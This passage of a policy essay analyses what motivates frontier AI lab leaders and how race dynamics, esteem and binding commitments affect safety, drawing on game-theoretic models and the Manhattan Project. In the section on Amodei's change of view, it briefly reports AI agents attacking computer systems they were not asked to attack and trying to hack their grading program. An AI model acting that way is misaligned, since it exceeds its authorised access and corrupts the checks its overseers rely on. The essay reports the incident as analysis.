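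A leader who wants credit for being first has to announce before the nearest rival does. An extra month of testing hardly threatens that credit if the next lab is a year behind, but the leader could lose it if the gap is only two weeks. This motive should therefore harm testing most just before a release in a close race. It should do less harm to long-range safety research, except where that research competes for the same chips.

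In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested how such races affect the quality of research, using a public archive of protein structures that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Structures that looked more important attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and did worse work on them. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

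A leader who enjoys the work gets that enjoyment every day the work continues. A pause in training new models would take away what such a leader likes best, but a delay in releasing a finished model need not, because researchers can start on the next one while testers examine the last. Enjoyment also affects which safety work gets done. A leader who follows their own interest will put good people on the absorbing scientific problem of working out what happens inside a neural network, and neglect the chore of checking who has access to the model's files.

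### What the leaders say about themselves

Altman's account of his motives has been fairly steady. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), he was asked for his personal reason for starting OpenAI. He replied that building AGI and making it a force for good would be among the most "exciting, interesting, impactful, positive" things anyone could do. His answer includes a safety condition, but most of the adjectives would apply equally to building AGI carelessly. He has also invited judgement, saying of the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, "The person you should hold accountable is me", according to Fortune (2025). A person who cared about their reputation would say this, though it is also easy to say.

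Altman is also open about wanting to win. In December 2025, after Google released a strong model, he declared a "code red", an eight-week push to improve OpenAI's products. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO* that Altman expected to do this once or twice a year as part of "making sure that we win in our space". The push delayed work on advertising and e-commerce, so OpenAI gave up some early revenue to compete on the quality of its models. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same, because customers leave for better models.

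Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014 for about $500 million, after turning down a higher offer from Zuckerberg. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he says he knew the founders were "sort of underselling" but that the mission mattered to him more than the money. His stake was 21%, according to a regulatory filing, which was worth about $105 million at that price. If Zuckerberg's offer was, for example, 20% higher, Hassabis gave up about $21 million and still became very rich.

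Hassabis's explanation in the same interview shows that he put other things ahead of money, including speed. He thought Google's enormous computing power would speed up progress towards AGI, and he says DeepMind wanted to be the first company to build it.

People who know Hassabis describe several motives. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called him the most competitive person he had ever met, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*. Former colleagues say he told staff to choose problems big enough to win a Nobel Prize. Google replied that the prize was never an end in itself. Before he was 18, Hassabis turned down a seven-figure offer so he could study science, according to Mallaby (2026) in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography written with his cooperation. He told Mallaby that when he works at two in the morning, he feels reality "screaming at me", as The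 Wire quotes him. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a tension in the biography between the pure scientist and the man who wants to play the pivotal part in humanity's dealings with another kind of intelligence. That ambition, unlike scientific curiosity, could not be satisfied by reading about somebody else's discovery.

These motives can conflict over safety. Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either OpenAI or DeepMind came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should collaborate, so that neither cut corners. Hassabis preferred to carry on alone. He may have wanted to be first, distrusted OpenAI, or believed DeepMind would be more careful.

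In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and said he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He seems to have chosen science over control, but Google's next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left, so Alphabet may have wanted the change at least as much as he did. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and oversees the Gemini models, so Hassabis's motives affect Gemini's release dates less than they did a year ago.

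Amodei says in Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* that as a teenager during the dot-com boom he had no interest in websites and wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth". His father died in 2006 of a rare illness that was then 50% fatal. Within four years, a new treatment made it 95% curable. Amodei moved from theoretical physics to biology, and later to AI because he thought the problems of biology were too complex for human researchers alone. Fortune (2025) reports that his father's death taught him "the urgency of solving the relevant problems".

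Amodei's father might have lived if a cure had come a little sooner, which gives Amodei a reason to hurry towards medical uses of AI. He gets angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down. He also fears catastrophe, which gives him a reason to wait, and both motives may be entirely sincere.

Amodei does not say he wants recognition, but his doctoral supervisor, Michael Berry, thought he was "kind of a proud person". Berry imagined that people had always applauded Amodei's achievements until he reached Princeton, where they mostly didn't. This is one professor's guess about a student from long ago, and it would describe many successful scientists.

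### How much people pay for such rewards

Wages can be used to check whether people really value such rewards, because a person who takes a worse-paid job gives up a measurable amount. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had job offers. He compared different offers to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would have made comparisons between scientists misleading. Firms that let their scientists publish offered roughly 20% to 25% less pay.

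The sample was small, and the average hides big differences. For *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked more than 1,900 doctoral students how much extra pay they would want for giving up the right to publish. The amounts varied widely, and some students wanted nothing extra. Scientists may also want to publish for the credit, for the pleasure of belonging to a field or to help their next job application. These motives matter separately here, but a wage gap doesn't show which of them a scientist has.

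Founders seem to accept lower pay as well. In *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?* (2000), Barton Hamilton compared self-employed American men with employees, using a survey from the 1980s. After ten years in business, the median self-employed man earned 35% less than he would have in a job. He found no sign that less able workers were choosing self-employment, and concluded that people stayed in business largely for non-financial rewards such as being their own boss.

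Later research suggests that this gap is smaller. Erik Hurst, Geng Li and Benjamin Pugsley estimated in *Are Household Surveys Like Tax Forms?* (2014) that the self-employed leave out about a quarter of their income when they answer surveys. If that applied to Hamilton's median man, he would earn about 87% of an employee's income (65/0.75), not 65%. Gustavo Manso argued in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (2016) that people can try a business and return to a job if it fails, so yearly earnings make the choice look worse than it is over a lifetime. Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein, in *Smart and Illicit* (2017), separated people who had incorporated their businesses from the rest of the self-employed and found that the incorporated group earned more than comparable employees. Lab founders are much more like the incorporated group than like the other self-employed.

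So people do give up income for interesting work and recognition, though perhaps less than Hamilton thought. If ordinary scientists will give up a noticeable amount, it shouldn't be surprising that lab leaders, who would hardly miss the money, choose these rewards over more of it.

### Esteem and hidden motives

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model how people earn esteem. In their model, a person does a good deed partly because they care about the cause, partly for any material reward, and partly for their image. Other people see the deed but have to guess the motive. They think better of someone who seems to care about the cause and worse of someone who seems greedy. The image reward therefore depends on how many people see the deed and what they conclude about the motive.

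People earn less esteem for a good deed when others suspect a hidden motive. Paying people for giving blood, for example, gives them a new reason to donate but also makes them look less generous, and the second effect can cancel the first. Publicity can also reduce the esteem people earn, because observers start to suspect that they are doing good in order to be seen.

In *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009), Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested whether paying people to help a charity works differently when others will know what they did. Participants earned money for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keys on a keyboard. Also paying the participants themselves made them work harder when nobody else would know, but had little effect when they had to tell the other participants what they had done.

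The public can see some of a lab's safety work, such as a postponed launch or a published test report, but not a security upgrade or a training run that someone quietly stopped. As an invented example, suppose either kind of measure requires a leader to give up 10 units of whatever they care about and brings 4 units of private satisfaction. The leader turns down an invisible measure, because 4 is less than 10. A visible measure would also bring 10 units of esteem if everyone thought it sincere. If the public is 80% sure it is sincere, it brings 8 units of esteem, for a total of 12, and the leader approves it. If the public is only 50% sure, the total is 9, and the leader turns it down.

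A leader who wants esteem will therefore tend to overspend on safety work that outsiders can see and underspend on the rest, even if the rest prevents more harm. Outside inspectors could reduce this imbalance by reporting on work the public can't observe. The example also suggests that if people dismiss every safety measure as marketing, leaders who want approval lose one reason to take such measures, though those who care about safety for its own sake would still have that reason.

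Critics have often questioned Amodei's motives. Some people at OpenAI saw his focus on safety as a route to control of the company, Big Technology reports. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it", which Amodei called "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Amodei also judges others by their motives, and has said that a company's leaders must be people "whose motivations are sincere".

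Amodei has also turned down an easy way to improve his image. At a private meeting with investors and advisers in 2026, a director suggested a campaign about the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. Amodei refused at once, saying that this time the question was closer to human survival, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. Anthropic later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including gravestones. This counts against the idea that he wants everyone to like him. He may still care a great deal what people who worry about AI think of him, and a cheerful campaign would have lowered their opinion.

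Hassabis's best-known good deed was DeepMind's free release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, along with predictions for 200 million of them. Fortune reports that more than three million researchers use it. Alphabet bore most of the cost in lost licensing income, while Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. In McDowell (2026), he presents the gift as part of his plan to build "the ultimate tool for science", and it has plainly helped a lot of scientists. Because the release was so visible, though, it is weak evidence of what he would do for a safety measure that nobody would hear of.

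### The Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb did dangerous work for a salary, with no equity to make them rich if it succeeded. Many joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that began in 1942, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued, and the project tested its first bomb that July.

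J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb in 1949 but stopped resisting after a more elegant design weakened his objections, even though the weapon was just as dangerous. He had to explain the change at a 1954 government hearing about his loyalty. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, as quoted in The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man*. He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said the 1949 design was clumsy, but the 1951 design was too sweet to argue with.

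When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he did AI research that he expected governments to use to terrorise people, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. He is usually considered the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that scientific curiosity was the most common reason his colleagues stayed. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

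Rotblat's departure is unusually good evidence of motive because it brought him no esteem at the time. He had agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reasons, and security officers suspected him of spying. Half a century later he shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons, but he could hardly have expected that in 1944.

The history also suggests that curious people do some safety work very well. When the physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, his colleagues worked through the physics and concluded that it would not. Radioactive fallout, a messier problem, got much less attention before the first test, and the army did not evacuate families living downwind. Secrecy was part of the reason, so the dullness of the work may not fully explain the neglect.

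The comparison with AI has serious limits. Los Alamos was a secret military laboratory in a world war, and its scientists did not decide where or whether to drop the bomb. Altman and Amodei chose to found their companies in peacetime, have far more say over what their companies release, and need paying customers. Oppenheimer's remark is also one man's recollection under hostile questioning. The Manhattan Project does show that removing equity would not remove the temptation to finish dangerous work, but it doesn't show how strong that temptation is for someone running a business.

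### Does caring about legacy make leaders careful?

Some evidence suggests that thinking about legacy makes people more considerate of the future. In *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber asked some participants to write about how they wanted future generations to remember them. These participants then gave more of a possible bonus to an environmental charity than others did. But the sums were only a few dollars, and the gift did not compete with anything else they wanted to be remembered for.

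Chief executives near retirement are a tougher test of the legacy motive, since they have good reason to think about what they will leave behind. Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan found in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem* (1991) that such executives spent less on research and development in their final years, and that owning shares reduced the cut. If a wish for a good legacy was at work, it was too weak to protect spending that would pay off under a successor. This gives some reason to doubt that the same wish would make a lab leader without shares protect the lab's long-term interests. But later research has questioned whether the cuts are real, and few of these executives probably expected historians to write about them, as Altman and Hassabis reasonably might.

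Even a leader who cares deeply about how they will be remembered may not choose caution. Suppose the three-month delay in the earlier example, which cut a lab's chance of building AGI first from 40% to 35%, also cut its chance of causing a disaster from 5% to 3%. The delay would lower the leader's chance of glory by 5 percentage points and their chance of disgrace by 2, so it is worthwhile only if disgrace would be more than two and a half times as bad as glory would be good. Many people would say disgrace is far worse than that.

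The answer changes if some disasters would cause human extinction. A leader blamed for a huge financial crash or a deadly leak would live with the disgrace, but extinction would leave nobody to judge them. If half of the possible disasters were extinctions, disgrace would have to be five times as bad as glory is good to justify the same delay. Concern for reputation therefore protects least against extinction, the worst outcome. Of the two motives, only concern about the deaths themselves gives a leader reason to avoid extinction, because it doesn't depend on anyone surviving to remember.

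The motive also weakens if the leader expects a rival to cause the harm anyway. Suppose the delay gives a rival the 5 points of chance that the leader's lab loses, and the leader thinks the rival would cause a disaster one time in five. The total chance of disaster then falls by only 1 point instead of 2. To justify waiting, a leader who wants to be remembered for preventing a disaster would again need to consider it five times as bad as glory is good, or ten times if half of the disasters left no survivors. A leader who only wants to avoid blame can ignore the rival's disasters, because historians would blame the rival. In this case, the narrower and more selfish motive makes a leader more willing to wait.

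## Beliefs about who should build advanced AI

A leader who expects a rival to cause a disaster has a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on money or fame. Several founders of frontier labs reasoned this way before they started their companies. They thought somebody would build advanced AI whatever they did, so it had better be them.

The argument has four premises.

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
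2. How well it goes depends on who builds it.
3. We would be more careful, or use it better, than whoever would otherwise get there first.
4. By joining in, we would not make the others hurry so much that this advantage disappears.

If all four premises are true, the founders should build advanced AI and stay near the frontier. The argument fails without the fourth premise, which is the hardest to check.

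### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

On 25 May 2015, about six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk in an email that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's posts.

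A month later, Altman suggested paying the new lab's researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator. Their gains would then be "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict. He saw early on that pay might distort decisions about AI, but his proposal did not address the wish to beat Google.

Musk felt that wish more strongly. In February 2016 he emailed Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also told Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best people. OpenAI had already joined a bidding war. On the day it launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. The raise didn't itself make anyone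 less safe, but it intensified the competition, even though OpenAI was founded as a better alternative.

Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei, so safety may not have been the whole reason. Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying he wanted an alternative to OpenAI and Google, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All of these founders had understandable reasons to distrust the existing labs, but they also increased the number of labs developing advanced AI.

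### Amodei's version

Amodei states the belief most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay in which he also announced the cofounders' pledge. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it probably became inevitable once people invented the transistor. He argues that if one company refuses to build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he cannot see how anyone would persuade them to stop. He therefore calls stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable".

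Amodei's arguments about rival companies and rival countries support different amounts of haste. American labs are closely matched, so a company that waits may soon fall behind. But Amodei thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity. He proposes denying China those chips and the tools to make them, which would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. On this view, a lead improves safety only if someone uses it to slow down.

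By September, Amodei (2026) had changed his mind and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

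Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. He compares studying the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults that worry him, so he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the danger. He still rejects a complete halt, but he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help where the law is an obstacle. He also wants governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

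### Leaders who think faster is better

Some people in the industry think rapid progress is a moral good in itself. In 2016, Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" and told developers to "choose hope over fear", according to a New York Times query in the email archive. He thought AI was much less likely to cause a catastrophe than disease or violence. By 2025 he was writing that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, so his view may have shifted somewhat. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has backed OpenAI, went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder.

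People who accept this argument would want a lab to hurry even if it had no rivals, whereas those who believe only that a careful lab should stay ahead would want it to slow down once its rivals disappeared.

The two groups may disagree less about morals than about risk. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths, a month's delay would mean 2.5 million more deaths. Even if we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, that delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 3,300. Andreessen would presumably reply that it would lower the chance by much less. Amodei feels the harm of delay keenly after his father's death, but he thinks the danger is far larger.

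Altman and Brockman hold parts of both views. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), they write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control. They ask every frontier lab to make the same commitment. In 2015 Altman thought nobody could stop AI. He now seems to think the labs could at least limit it together, which weakens the first premise of his original argument.

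### A race without money

The belief could make everyone less safe even if every founder were sincere. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how this might happen, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

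| Outcome | What it is worth to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and its AI works | 1 − *e* |
| The winner causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, written *e*, is how much worse a team considers a rival's win than its own. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it, because it gets *s* on average where it would have got *s*(1 − *e*). But the team also wins one time in *n*, and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster when it does, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

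*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If that formula gives a number above 1, every team chooses total safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

With two teams and *µ* set at 1, if enmity is 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity is 0.5, both choose total safety and the chance is zero. The higher enmity is also worse for the teams themselves, because each can expect a result worth only 0.25, whereas both would expect 0.5 if they could agree on total safety.

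More teams make disaster more likely. With five teams and the same *µ*, the chance of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1 and 60% at an enmity of 0.5. OpenAI's point about competition is a reasonable reply, since the model covers accidents but not the danger that having only one or two labs might make it easier for somebody to seize power.

What teams know about capability also matters. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when *µ* is 1.

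| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that knowing teams' capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. They thought AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing about any team's capability, including their own, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Labs today publish test scores with most new models, so they are probably closer to knowing every team's capability. Friendlier relations between labs would still reduce the danger but not remove it.

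None of the model's payoffs are monetary, so Altman's lack of equity and the Anthropic pledges would not change any number in the table, as long as the leaders still cared who won. A leader who is convinced that a rival's success would be terrible has high enmity almost by definition. Musk, when he worried about DeepMind's "one mind", and Amodei, when he worried about a global dictatorship run from Beijing, were describing the conditions under which the model predicts the most dangerous race. They may be right about their rivals, and high enmity towards a would-be dictator is reasonable, but it still makes a race more dangerous.

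Mistrust can have a similar effect without any enmity. Suppose two teams don't mind who wins, but each wrongly expects the other to settle for a safety level of 0.5. Each then wants to win because it thinks it is more careful. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.83, which makes the chance of disaster 17%. If they had understood each other's intentions, both would have chosen total safety. This example uses the paper's assumptions but doesn't appear in it. A lab could make everyone safer by convincing rivals that it is careful, though telling them how capable it is may be dangerous.

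### When a careful team can commit itself

Teams in the 2013 model can't make promises, but the results change a great deal if one team can bind itself to total safety and the others know it. The following figures extend the model to that case, with *µ* and enmity both set to 1 and no team's capability known.

| Teams | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two racing | 50% |
| One racing, one bound to total safety | 12% |
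| Three racing | 67% |
| Two racing, one bound to total safety | 50% |

In the second row, the racing team raises its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. It can beat such a slow opponent without cutting many corners, and cutting more would mostly increase the chance of ruining its own victory. The careful team wins only a third of the time, but its result is worth 0.33 on average, compared with 0.25 if it had raced. The careful team would be tempted to cut corners once its rival had settled on 0.82, so its promise works only if it is binding.

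The last two rows are relevant to Anthropic's founding. A third lab that races like the others raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. A third lab that is bound to total safety leaves it at almost exactly 50%, because the other two are still racing and the careful lab wins less than 4% of the time. A careful newcomer therefore does little good unless it changes how the others behave.

*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), by The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira, models developers who can choose to make binding agreements to act safely. In the model, these agreements worked well if somebody punished those who broke them. Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) adds that shared safety work becomes more valuable as more developers take part, which can make cooperation more attractive than working alone.

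Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a related argument about countries in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). If superintelligence would be as powerful as advocates of racing believe, then racing for it risks war and loss of control, and governments that understood this should prefer a joint halt. Such governments would race only because they didn't trust each other to stop. Better ways to check what the other side is doing could then be enough to end the race, whereas two teams with an enmity of 1 would still be tempted to cheat.

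All these models simplify heavily. They mostly treat safety as purely a disadvantage for a lab, although customers may prefer a safer product. The 2013 model also has a single race with a single winner, while real labs release many AI systems and can learn from small accidents. The exact percentages mean very little for OpenAI or Anthropic. The models are more useful for showing which facts matter, such as whether a lab's promises are binding and whether its rivals respond.

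In his September plan, Amodei wants to make labs' promises more believable by having each lab give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators could then verify whether the lab keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has begun doing this without waiting for the other labs. Evaluators can't force a lab to keep its commitments, but they make it harder to break them secretly.

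### Why the most optimistic person decides

The race model takes the number of teams as fixed, but a separate problem may explain why there are so many. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each judges honestly whether the action would do more good than harm. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it, so whether it goes ahead depends on the judgment of the most optimistic person.

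Suppose that founding another frontier lab would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and that people's errors in judging it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it a good idea. If four people are in a position to found a lab, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. With ten people, it is 82%. These results don't require anyone to be selfish or biased towards action.

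The curse may help make the first premise of the founders' argument true. The most optimistic person starts building, and more cautious people conclude that AI is coming anyway and that they had better join in. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Rotblat, the physicist who later left the Manhattan Project. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible and resolved to tell nobody. When war came, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and helped start Britain's atomic project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

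The same problem can cause an attempt to slow down to fail, since one lab's refusal may be enough to end it. If a joint slowdown had a true value of +1 and five labs each judged it honestly with the same size of error, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would refuse. A failed agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of the labs acted in bad faith.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement recommends. Before acting, a founder could ask what it means if no one else thinks the idea is good. In one version of their model, two people should each act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it at more than 1. Voting is another remedy. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them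 after a conference settled on safety guidelines.

A vote among lab leaders would be biased, though, because most people who thought building advanced AI was too dangerous never founded a lab and so would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem and discuss letting everyone affected take part, which for AI would mean almost everyone.

They also admit that history may count against their argument, because dissidents who ignored the majority started much of what people now call progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* develops this point, arguing that acting alone has mostly turned out well. But successes may be easier to remember than failures, and a record of useful inventions is weak evidence about a technology whose worst outcome nobody could recover from. The calculation behind the curse assumes that people make independent mistakes. AI founders read the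 same essays and have often worked together, so they probably make similar mistakes. That would lower the chance that one of them is a lone optimist but raise the chance that they are all wrong.

### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Amodei's best answer to these problems is that Anthropic changes what other labs do. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its policies to avoid losing staff and customers to it. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

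Some of the record fits this account. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Anthropic also supported transparency laws that California and New York have since passed. Because Anthropic would have to obey such laws itself, its support probably helped answer the complaint that they were unworkable. But governments were pressing labs to publish safety policies during the same months, so OpenAI and Google might have done so without Anthropic's example.

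Safety research is another reason to build frontier models. If Amodei is right that researchers learn the most about what goes wrong by studying the most capable models, a safety team without such a model will miss a lot. But this is a stronger argument for giving safety researchers access to these models than for competing to build them. Outside researchers could study the same faults if labs gave them access, and embedding evaluators in labs is a step toward that.

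On the fourth premise, Amodei accepts that a leading lab can do more to raise other labs' standards, but that it also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly, but well enough that AI is safer than it would be if the company didn't exist. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so this is a judgement and will probably remain one.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that whether a lab like Anthropic should build advanced AI depends on how hard the safety problem is. If the problem mainly requires competence and care, such a lab could solve it, and having one in the lead is good. If the problem is much harder, even the best lab may fail to solve it, and being safer than its rivals would do little to justify building the technology.

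### Whether the belief excuses any speed

Critics reply that the belief can justify almost any pace. A lab can argue that it must catch up to have any influence or, if it is already ahead, that it must protect its lead. It can always point to a rival careless or authoritarian enough to make losing look unacceptable. When a lab races because it expects others to, it also gives them the same excuse.

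In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the first premise, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because companies pursue profit and regulation can change what is profitable. He also points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei warns about. Quartz made a similar complaint about Amodei's January essay, saying that he described the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap while helping to lead the pursuit of that money.

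Some former allies are harsher. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who says that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is a secondhand account, but the researchers he describes share Anthropic's fears and would once have been glad to see it in the lead. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Someone who believes that and keeps working at a frontier lab must think the chance would be higher if the lab closed.

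The critics' best evidence comes from Anthropic's plans for AI that improves itself. In September Amodei wrote that companies must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". In October Mowshowitz read the company's stock market filing and concluded that self-improving AI was its core business plan, that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it, and that it would slow its development only if the whole industry did. A lab could hold both positions honestly if it meant to be careful and feared that rivals wouldn't be. But the same belief would also work as an excuse, because the company could keep describing the danger while citing its rivals' behaviour as a reason to continue.

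The belief is also suspiciously convenient for anyone who wants money, control or the pleasure of discovery, since it justifies what they already wanted to do. That doesn't make it false, and people with no shares in a lab have acted on it too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how the lab developed, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Even this support was not clearly disinterested, because Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei at the time and her brother worked at OpenAI.

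Some lab leaders may sincerely believe it is safer for their own lab to build advanced AI first, while others may use that belief as an excuse. Both would say much the same things in public, but they should act differently when their lab has a comfortable lead. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a sincere believer could spend five of those months on safety testing and still finish first. A leader who keeps widening the gap instead either wants something other than safety or thinks the lead is less secure than it looks. Outsiders can estimate leads from published test scores, but labs also have stronger models they haven't released, so the leader's private estimate would be better evidence.

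Another test is whether a leader would let someone else win. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Leaders who believe only that a careful lab should build AGI first ought to be able to name a rival they would help and say what it would have to do to qualify, because if no rival could ever qualify, their belief is really that their own lab should win.

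Amodei called substantial slowing untenable in January but asked for it in September, after AI development had sped up and agents had done real damage. If his belief were just an excuse for building at any speed, it would not have changed in this way. Trent suspects a commercial motive and says that the call to slow the frontier protects the leading company from competition. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models were struggling compared with OpenAI's that summer, which would have given Anthropic a reason to want its rivals slowed. A commercial motive could explain Amodei's proposal whether Anthropic was ahead or behind, so the timing is weak evidence for one.

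Amodei has also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can check a promise like that only if the company says beforehand which results would make it stop, and lets people outside the company see those results.

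## How investors and staff constrain a leader who does not want money

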